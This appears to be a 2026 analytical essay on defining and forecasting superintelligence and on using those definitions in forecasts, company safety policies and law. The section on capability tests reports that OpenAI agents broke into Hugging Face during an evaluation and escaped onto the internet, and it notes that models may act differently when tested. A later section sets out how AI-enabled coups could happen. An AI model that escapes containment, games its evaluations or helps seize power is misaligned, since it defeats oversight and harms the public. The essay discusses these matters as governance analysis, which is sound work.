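This is a good definition for a forecast because it specifies the comparison group, the breadth, the date of the human standard and the price. The price matters because a system that cost a thousand times as much as a lawyer would not change many law firms. A footnote on the same page defines AGI as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of performance and has no price limit.

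In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because these dates are conditional, someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the overall chance by 2050 at 80% of 50%, or 40%. Based on the experts' 75% date of 2065, that person would not reach an even chance until the late 2050s.

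Letting the panel decide solves the problem of who judges, but members then have to predict what their colleagues will think, including any shared mistakes, instead of what will happen. Even FRI confused the two when reporting a result. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, FRI corrected a figure it had presented as the probability of a scenario. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match to reality.

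In another survey that FRI helped to run, economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes this scenario as one in which AI completes years of research in days, produces prize-worthy creative work and acts with as much agency as a chief executive. The question combines something like both definitions. If AI sped up research but could not run a company, the forecasters would have to decide which part mattered more. The 14% also does not help anyone predict either part separately.

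The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a clearer question about acceleration. Forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the rate of that fixed baseline period. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters still need a way to compare progress in the two periods, and the question covers only progress in AI, not in science more broadly.

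Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, uses specific tests instead. To count as the first general AI system, a single system must pass a long adversarial conversation test, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and score highly on sets of exam and programming questions. Judges could check all of this without trusting the developer. But a system could fail only because it lacked good robot hands, or pass and still be poor at running a business. Metaculus's question on superintelligence requires a system that can match the best people at any task people can do. That standard is more informative about the consequences but would be much harder to check.

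### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, divides the path to superintelligence into stages. In August 2026 it defined one stage, the Automated Coder, as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next stage is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The last stage is ASI, which the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

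| Milestone | Most recent forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 2028, on one extrapolation | April 2026 |
| SAR | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| TED-AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| ASI | July 2034 | December 2025 |

The coding date comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and assumes that events keep moving at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The ASI date is the model's typical value, as 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The four dates don't form a consistent timetable. An AI that replaced every researcher would also do the coding, so the older Automated Coder date is obsolete if the SAR forecast is right. The ASI date is probably obsolete too.

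Lifland's median for SAR moved from around 2030 to 2027 in November, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which Lifland and his co-authors interpret as showing that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that figure by November 2026. Their methods now give median dates for SAR between February 2027 and the middle of 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. These medians share one definition and differ by about a year and a half, while the answers to AI Impacts' two questions differ by 56 years.

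Wording doesn't explain every difference, however. TED-AI has to beat top experts, while FRI's AGI only has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile, so judging by the definitions alone, TED-AI should arrive later. Lifland and his co-authors nevertheless give it roughly an even chance of arriving before 2028, two decades before the FRI panel's median. FRI's requirements on price, commercial release and a majority vote might add a few years, but hardly twenty. Most of the difference must come from what the forecasters believe about AI, and perhaps from the evidence that appeared between May and November.

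Defining a milestone by a company's choice is more precise than calling a system "superhuman", but only the company knows what it would choose. Answers to related questions have been inconsistent. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the latest model made their work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Tadepalli calculates that even with a sevenfold speedup, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and he doubts it would accept that trade. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. On Tadepalli's assumptions, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

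The companies, the questions and the models being compared all differ, so 12 and 1.3 estimate different quantities. But the trade-off question is probably better, because it makes people think about what they would lose. Tadepalli also suspects that people who claim to be 12 times as productive would be reluctant to call themselves 1,100% more productive.

His main objection concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. Faster AI research is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but not that the resulting systems would surpass top experts in every other field, because those fields may need data that AI laboratories can't collect quickly. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt this step, and METR's report doesn't address it.

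The forecast also depends on how well tests reflect ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such projections with OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. From June to October, the length of real tasks that agents completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's benchmark trend would predict. This is a good reason to be cautious about extrapolating from tasks with clear answers, though it doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, which uses a different measure.

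Separate milestones at least let us say where people disagree. Tadepalli treats TED-AI in 2027 as a prediction of superintelligence, whereas the AI Futures Project reserves that word for a later stage. thezvi also uses the word for a system that only automates AI R&D. So "superintelligence in 2027" can mean any of three things. thezvi puts even SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### One trajectory, three dates

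An invented example shows how far apart the dates from the two definitions can be, even when everyone agrees about the technology. Suppose that at the start of 2027 AI can do 50% of the tasks in research and in every other organisation, and that this share rises steadily by ten percentage points a year. AI does its tasks instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. By the bottleneck formula, research speeds up by a factor of 1 divided by the share of tasks that people still do.

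| Start of year | Share AI can do | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 2 times |
| 2028 | 60% | 2.5 times |
| 2029 | 70% | 3.3 times |
| 2030 | 80% | 5 times |
| 2031 | 90% | 10 times |
| 2032 | 100% | No limit from human work |

Science reaches three times its old speed in about September 2028, when the share passes two thirds, and ten times its old speed at the start of 2031. AI cannot do all the work of an organisation until 2032. Three forecasters who agree on every number in the table could therefore give three different dates for superintelligence, if each used a different one of these thresholds.

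Changing the assumptions moves some dates more than others. If AI does its tasks ten times as fast as people instead of instantly, the rate of scientific research triples in mid-2029 and doesn't reach tenfold until 2032, the same year in which AI can replace an organisation. If the share rises by only five points a year, tripling moves to spring 2030, the tenfold rate to 2035 and full automation to 2037. The gap between the earliest and latest dates then grows from just over three years to almost seven.

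The last few tasks may also be the hardest to automate. Suppose that each year AI takes over a third of the remaining human work, instead of a fixed ten percentage points. People then do 33% of the tasks at the start of 2028 and just under 10% at the start of 2031. Science still reaches triple its speed in 2028 and ten times its speed at about the start of 2031, but no organisation is ever fully automated because some human work always remains. A forecast of full automation is therefore very sensitive to the last few percent of the work. It is less sensitive if the definition allows a small remainder, such as 5%, or leaves out work that people do only because the law requires it.

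### Altman's predictions of February 2026

Prominent predictions often combine several claims with different meanings and deadlines. In March 2025, Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how to separate such claims and translates Anthropic's expectation into checkable terms. Altman's remarks at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 need the same treatment. Angelo (2026) quotes most of them in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*.

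Altman said that "early versions of true superintelligence" "may be" only a couple of years away, which means about February 2028. But "early versions" has no clear test, and "may be" means the claim wouldn't be wrong even if nothing happened by then. The forecast would be easier to check using OpenAI's April definition, which is AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when AI assists them. An independent body could choose a range of difficult tasks, specify which AI the people may use, and have judges compare the results without knowing which side produced them.

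His most precise date was for a different claim, that by the end of 2028 more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside them. Checking this requires a way to add up human and machine thinking, such as counting hours. If 8 billion people are awake for 16 hours a day, data centres running all day would need about 5.3 billion copies of an AI model working at human speed to match them, or about 107 million working 50 times as fast.

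Outsiders could estimate the number of copies from chips and electricity use, but the result would depend heavily on how an hour of a copy's work compares with an hour of a person's. There is no obvious way to make that comparison for a copy that is excellent at mathematics and very bad at planning. The claim could also come true without AI meeting either criterion, because a hundred million fast copies would count even if they answered only trivial questions or nobody used them.

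Altman also said that superintelligence would at some point do "a better job being the CEO of a major company than any executive", including himself. He gave no date for this, though readers may assume that his two-year forecast covers it. A fair trial would assign AI or human chief executives to similar companies at random and compare the results. Suppose profitability has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across companies, and a better chief executive adds three points. A one-year trial would then need roughly 1,600 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A positive result would show only that the AI was better than the average human chief executive in the trial. Comparing it with the best would be harder, because nobody knows how much of a famous executive's record was luck.

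His claim that superintelligence would do better research than the best scientists also lacks a date, but it is easier to test, at least in mathematics and computer science. A panel could keep a set of unsolved problems secret until the test begins, give them to both the AI and leading researchers, and count the solutions after a year. In medicine, the test would take as long as the experiments do.

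Only two of the four claims have dates, and neither of those two has a measure. Altman was less certain than the headlines suggested. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* quotes him as saying "sometimes our best guesses are wrong".

### A Kardashev-style scale

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, November 2025) is a more formal attempt to define checkable levels. It is modelled on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. Its levels run from fixed automation at AAI-0 to AGI at AAI-4 and superintelligence at AAI-5. The scale rates a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination, physical embodiment, accuracy of its world model, and economic output. A weighted geometric mean combines the ratings into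 one index.

The scale also measures how much a system improves itself per unit of the resources it decides to use. Chojecki sensibly credits a revision only with the gain beyond that of a frozen copy of the system. If a system's score on unseen tasks rises from 0.60 to 0.72 after it revises itself, while the frozen copy's score rises from 0.60 to 0.63 because the later test was easier, the revision gets credit for 0.09. Estimates of acceleration at AI companies usually lack this kind of controlled comparison. Chojecki's calculation also accounts for how much of the proposing, implementing and checking the system did without people. Two further tests measure whether the system can maintain its performance when its environment changes and whether it can extend its abilities on its own.

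Measures of coordination and economic output are close to what the organisation criterion requires. The self-improvement measure is related to the acceleration criterion but narrower, since it covers no research beyond self-improvement.

The index multiplies the ratings, so a single zero makes the index zero, however good the other nine are. A system with no physical abilities would score zero even if it could run a bank superbly, unless embodiment had no weight. If the weights were equal and the other nine ratings were perfect, raising that one rating from 0 to 0.01 would lift the index from 0 to about 0.63. A geometric mean is meant to penalise lopsided systems, but when a rating is near zero, tiny differences in measurement can change the result greatly.

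The ratings are also capped at 1. On each axis, 0 is a baseline such as a well-tuned single language model, and 1 is a reference such as the performance of a team of experts. A system that far surpasses the team still scores 1, so the index alone can't separate expert-level AI from superintelligence. The ratings also depend on the choice of baselines, references, weights and thresholds. Changing a reference from a good team to an excellent one could delay when AI reaches a level by years, without any change in the AI.

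Chojecki's experiments use synthetic data, which can illustrate the scale but can't show that its levels predict anything about real systems. He also proves that an AAI-3 agent eventually becomes AAI-5 if it meets certain conditions, including fast enough improvement. Forecasters disagree about whether improvement will stay fast enough, and the proof doesn't establish when the agent would reach AAI-5.

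## Which definition serves governance

If a forecast uses a poor definition, people may plan for the wrong year. A poor definition in a law can stop harmless work, or leave a dangerous system unregulated until it has hurt someone. Companies also have a reason to avoid meeting a legal definition, so regulators have to expect them to try.

### What a rule needs

A rule about superintelligence needs a trigger, the condition that brings its duties into force. Regulators have to be able to test for this condition before harm happens. Companies shouldn't be able to escape it with a superficial change, such as keeping a few employees to sign documents. The condition also has to fit the danger, because a good trigger for a rule against AI-designed viruses may be useless in a rule against seizures of power.

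An effect definition tends to trigger late. Suppose a company finishes a system on January 1 that doubles the pace of its research, and a law applies once the doubling has lasted six months. If an outside assessment then took eleven weeks, as METR's study of Anthropic did, it would finish in mid-September. By then the company would have made as much progress as it would have in about 17 months at the old pace. Anyone who stole a copy in March would have had it for half a year before the law applied even to the company.

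A capability definition can apply before anyone uses the system, but it depends on good tests. Testers may fail to bring out an ability the model has, and developers may train the model on questions similar to those in the test. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

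Even a real attack may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the company's policy on severe risks, a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal.

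Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the July attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain its threshold. The model had exploited an unknown flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) also reported that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. Severity matters only for the first condition, which also requires an ability to break into "many" systems, and a single successful attack doesn't establish that. The attack may still have met the second condition, depending on whether the agents' strategy was new, how well defended Hugging Face was and how much direction the agents had been given.

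OpenAI dealt with uncertainty differently in August. Test results and expert assessments of Astra led it to conclude that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capabilities, and it announced this without waiting for proof that the model had them. A law could use the same standard and require safeguards until the developer has shown that a model is below the threshold. This would sometimes delay a harmless model, but a delay is easier to reverse than a large cyberattack. But the developer should not choose the tests alone, because it could pick ones so hard that even a dangerous model would fail them and appear to be below the threshold.

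The American government has tried keeping the tests secret. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the questions are any good. A company that disputes its result may struggle to find out what went wrong.

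### Acceleration thresholds in company policies

The leading AI companies already use forms of the acceleration criterion as thresholds in their voluntary safety policies, but these thresholds cover only AI R&D. A model that made drug discovery ten times as fast but didn't help to build better AI would cross none of them, although the companies have separate thresholds for biological risks.

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. One way it described the AI R&D threshold was as the point at which AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, or only doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that AI must double the pace of AI progress to meet the threshold.

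The two readings give different results. If twice the research effort brings only 1.7 times the progress, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure for duplicated work implies, researchers could become twice as productive well before progress doubled. The word "attributable" also matters, because METR attributed most but not all of Anthropic's estimated doubling to AI, which would put AI's own contribution somewhat below a doubling. METR also used a later baseline than 2018 to 2024, so its estimate doesn't directly show whether the threshold has been met.

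The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical either through a capability, by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or through an effect, by causing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024". For the effect to count, the faster pace must last for several months.

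*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, criticises this threshold for three reasons. It would trigger too late, after about three years' worth of progress. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a model had crossed it, and self-improvement was the only risk category in the report on GPT-5.5 with no external evaluators. Nobody could measure the threshold reliably either, because the framework doesn't define a generational improvement or specify how many months "several" is.

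The figure of three years depends on that missing number. At five times the old pace, three months produce 15 months of progress and six months produce 30. Three years of progress takes a little over seven months, or less if progress was already speeding up before it reached the fivefold rate. Even three months is a long time to wait before requiring safeguards. The first condition could apply earlier because it doesn't require acceleration, but whether a system is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" is no easier to test.

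The essay proposes that developers halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, as judged by an independent body. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. This capability test would remove much of the vagueness because it has a numerical threshold and an outside judge. But it would be slow and expensive to prepare, because testers would need a collection of tasks that take skilled people months, and would need to know how long people take to do them.

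The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates two AI R&D thresholds that OpenAI combines. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The framework doesn't specify a multiple for "substantially". A model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at a comparable total cost.

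The automation level is in effect a small-organisation criterion. It specifies the kind of group, requires the model to replace any group of that kind, and limits the cost. Google could test it by giving a model the next projects of several teams and comparing the results, even before the model had changed the pace of research. A fair comparison would be hard, since research projects differ and some fail through bad luck, but it would be easier than working out how much of a company's overall acceleration came from AI.

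### When leaders no longer need people's cooperation

The main argument for using the organisation criterion in governance concerns political power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and workers.
2. Some of them may refuse, warn others or resign, which makes the attempt harder.
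3. AI that can do the work of armies and ministries makes their cooperation unnecessary.
4. The AI may be loyal to whoever controls it.
5. A very small group could therefore seize power without persuading anyone else.

Soldiers have sometimes provided this check. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A robot force that obeyed the plotters would have stormed it.

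On this argument, the organisation criterion is directly related to the danger. An AI that replaces a security ministry removes the people who could object, whereas an AI that triples the rate of science while thousands of scientists keep working leaves those scientists able to object. Because the AI need not be cleverer than the people it replaces, even the replacement version of the criterion is demanding enough for this danger.

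A rule that takes effect only when AI can do all the work of an organisation may still come too late. Suppose an illegal order needs 50 officials in a ministry to carry it out, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is about 8%. If AI that always complies takes over the work of 25 of them, the chance rises to 28%, and if it takes over the work of 45, to 77%. By then most of the protection has gone, but the ministry still needs five people, so the AI doesn't meet the definition. Real officials influence one another, and one refusal may encourage others, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the protection can shrink.

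Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe two routes to a coup that don't depend on replacing a whole organisation. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that a government or army later adopts. A small group could also get exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, weapons development or hacking. A definition that requires AI to do all the work of an organisation would miss both routes.

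Another objection concerns step 4, because AI doesn't have to be obedient. Developers could train systems to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend. Such systems might be a better safeguard than frightened officials, many of whom have carried out terrible orders. But a leader who controls the training may be able to remove the refusals from every copy at once, whereas they would have to persuade 50 officials one at a time.

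The kind of organisation also matters much more here than its size. AI that runs a small presidential guard might remove a very important check on political power, while a taxi company run by AI removes almost none. A rule could therefore apply to particular functions, such as the use of force, and require a minimum number of people from independent bodies who can stop an order. They would need enough time and information to judge the order rather than just sign it.

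The organisation criterion is also relevant to jobs and market concentration. Some labour laws depend on the number of employees. The American law requiring 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, for example, generally applies to employers with at least 100 workers, so it would not cover a firm with 50 employees and a million AI copies. Regulators could count copies or output instead, without deciding whether the AI was superintelligent. A firm could dismiss nine tenths of its staff long before AI did all the firm's work.

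Competition authorities can already measure revenue and market share. In Imas, Koh and Legg's model of firm size, a giant AI firm appears only under strong assumptions about coordination. But thousands of small, competing AI-run firms may all rent their AI from one developer. An authority that looked only for a single AI that could replace a large corporation could miss the developer's power over them.

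### When institutions have less time

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the main argument for the acceleration criterion. If AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, new weapons, new ways of concentrating power and moral questions about digital minds may arrive within a few years of each other. Elections, court cases and treaties would not automatically speed up. Governments would have to make more decisions in less time, with less chance to learn from mistakes.

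Nuclear weapons illustrate the problem. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States bombed Hiroshima six years and eight months later. At ten times the pace, the same development would take eight months. The treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons came into force in 1970, almost 25 years after Hiroshima. If technology advanced ten times as fast but diplomacy still took 25 years, a treaty on a new invention would come after 250 years' worth of further technological progress.

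The comparison exaggerates the likely speed, because faster thinking would have done less to shorten the construction of the Manhattan Project's plants. Still, even a threefold acceleration could leave institutions behind.

Of the two definitions, only the one based on scientific acceleration measures the danger that new technologies will arrive faster than regulators can respond. A hundred thousand AI-run insurers could completely change employment without producing any new weapons. If science went several times as fast, regulators would have less time to respond, even if people still ran every laboratory and ministry.

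MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should prepare early because they can't leave every problem for more capable AI to solve later. Some early decisions may be hard to reverse, and a small group could gain lasting power before AI that might help prevent this is available. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to prepare early than to use the acceleration criterion as a trigger, since time is already short by the time world science has tripled its speed.

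AI might also speed up the response. It could draft rules, check whether companies comply with a treaty, or design a vaccine as quickly as someone else designs a virus. The danger depends on how far discovery outpaces the response, but the criterion measures only the speed of discovery. Faster drafting may not help much where negotiation or the need for public consent causes the delay.

An overall rate also hides dangerous progress in a small field. Suppose, with invented figures, that research relevant to engineering viruses accounts for 0.1% of scientific progress, and AI makes it 20 times as fast. Science as a whole speeds up by less than 2%, which is too little to cross a threshold based on the overall rate. A test of whether the model could help someone make a dangerous virus might still detect the danger.

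A company can also game a threshold based on research acceleration by pausing its research. Its measured progress slows, but it still has the system that caused the acceleration. And companies control most of the evidence about what caused an acceleration.

These weaknesses matter less if crossing the threshold leads only to a duty to report. An overestimate would then mean some extra paperwork for a company, whereas under a ban it could close a laboratory. American legislators may be moving towards reporting duties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. It would also expand the reporting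 of safety incidents.

### Definitions in laws, bills and campaigns

Most public documents about superintelligence use neither definition. They compare AI with human abilities, describe the harm it could do, or measure computing power instead of defining superintelligence.

| Document | What counts as superintelligence | Measurable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement, 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
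| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | AI that works autonomously for long periods, at least matches humans in most domains, and could modify itself to escape control | 10²⁶ training operations |
| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | 10²⁴ training operations |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | AI that surpasses humans across most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity | 10²⁵ training operations, adjusted annually |
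| EU AI Act, 2024 | No definition | 10²⁵ training operations |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | No definition | 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called in October 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its definition is close to Bostrom's. A campaign can use such a broad definition because signatories only have to agree on the general aim. But a prosecutor enforcing a ban with that definition would have to prove that a system outperformed everyone at essentially everything, which nobody could do before the system was built.

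The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy. It defines superintelligence by three criteria, and a system must meet all of them or be easy to modify so that it does. An AI that only matched people in most domains could meet the definition, while one that exceeded people in every domain but could not change itself would not. The duty to take part in testing applies to systems above the threshold for computing power, whether or not they meet this definition.

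The draft international agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, defines the term by the danger that most concerns MIRI, the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a system could cause this, so the draft bans training above a certain amount of computing power and doesn't require inspectors to establish what each system can do.

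Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a bill that is the most direct attempt to put the idea into American law. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to oversee the industry. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune advanced systems until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. Some reckless breaches could bring up to 20 years in prison.

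The "or" in the bill's definition makes it very broad. An AI that surpassed people across 60% of fields would count even if it was harmless, and so would a narrow system that could only design a virus capable of killing everyone. The criterion about surpassing people needs a list of fields and a group of people to compare the AI with. The criterion about deadly capabilities is better aimed at the danger but harder to test. These gaps matter more than they would in a company policy because the bill carries long prison sentences.

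The bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, which is the provision closest to the acceleration criterion. It could apply to an AI system that does research but is not itself superintelligent, which makes sense if the aim is to act early. But a broad reading could also cover an ordinary coding assistant, since engineers might use one to write part of a more advanced system. Requiring a minimum effect on the speed of AI R&D would narrow the provision, but regulators would then have to measure that effect.

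Computing power avoids many of these arguments because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is a poor measure of ability. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then in just over four years developers would need only a hundredth of today's computing power to reach the same ability. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would then miss systems as capable as those it was meant to cover. The Sanders–Casar bill addresses this by having the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year.

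Training computation also doesn't measure how many copies of a model its owner runs. A company could train one model just below the threshold and then use ten thousand copies to run a large organisation, so a rule about replacing organisations would need to cover the computing power used to run models as well. A revenue threshold keeps heavy duties away from small firms, but it could miss a well-funded laboratory that builds a dangerous system before selling anything.

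The European Union's AI Act uses computing power as a first filter. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that the model doesn't. Regulators can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. Using computing power to identify models early and evidence about capabilities to revise the result is more sensible than using either measure alone, although it still depends on the quality of the tests.

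### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

President Donald Trump made the terminology more confusing on September 29, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, but they don't have to change earlier regulations, contracts or grants. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text.

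The new name reflects Trump's view that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". He told the United Nations this a week before the change, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The White House's fact sheet presented the new name as a better description of what current systems can do. But Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already a term of art, and Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts considered the new usage more aspirational than accurate.

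For now, the order defines "Super Intelligence" the way federal law defines "artificial intelligence", as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* reproduces an order from January 2025 that used the same statutory definition for AI, so only the name has changed. A spam filter would probably count as Super Intelligence, because it decides which messages to hide. The definition doesn't require any comparison with human ability or any effect on organisations or science.

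The order has little immediate legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm analysis, explains that it changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and has no penalties. Trump has put more pressure on people than the order does. On October 8 he posted that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* that in November, during a nationwide halt to flights, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin about a possible AI error, and Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here".

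The order could matter more if Congress adopted a new definition. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose legislative language for one. In the proposal, the adviser has to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, and include any necessary changes to other laws. The definition also has to reflect the capabilities in the order's first section, which describes current systems as amplifying human ingenuity and letting people achieve "what was previously impossible" in science, medicine and nearly every other domain.

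That description is closer to the acceleration criterion than to the organisation criterion, but it includes no rate or test. It also fits microscopes, which let people do what was previously impossible. If Congress replaced the existing definition with a demanding one based on this description, laws written for AI in general might stop covering ordinary systems, such as programs that screen job applications. A very loose definition could bring more software under those laws.

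By the end of November, nobody had publicly reported that the proposal had appeared. Even so, the adviser may have delivered it on time, since the order doesn't require the White House to publish it. Only Congress can change the statute, and from January both chambers will have Democratic majorities. Bills that the old Congress hasn't passed, including the Sanders–Casar ban, will expire, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

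On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Arnold & Porter describe its four layers of control. Companies would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity. An internal team would check that the controls worked, an independent external auditor or evaluator would assess them, and an independent board committee would oversee the process.

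Despite its title, the accord applies its commitments to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", so no one has to decide whether a model is superintelligent before they apply. The commitments are voluntary, but Arnold & Porter note that a company that publicly promised these controls and ignored them might face action for deceptive practices, and that customers might write the same controls into their contracts.

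The name may also spread to private companies. On November 28 Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. If the SEC adopted such a rule with the order's current definition, a company that used AI only to filter its email might have to describe the filter to investors as super intelligence.
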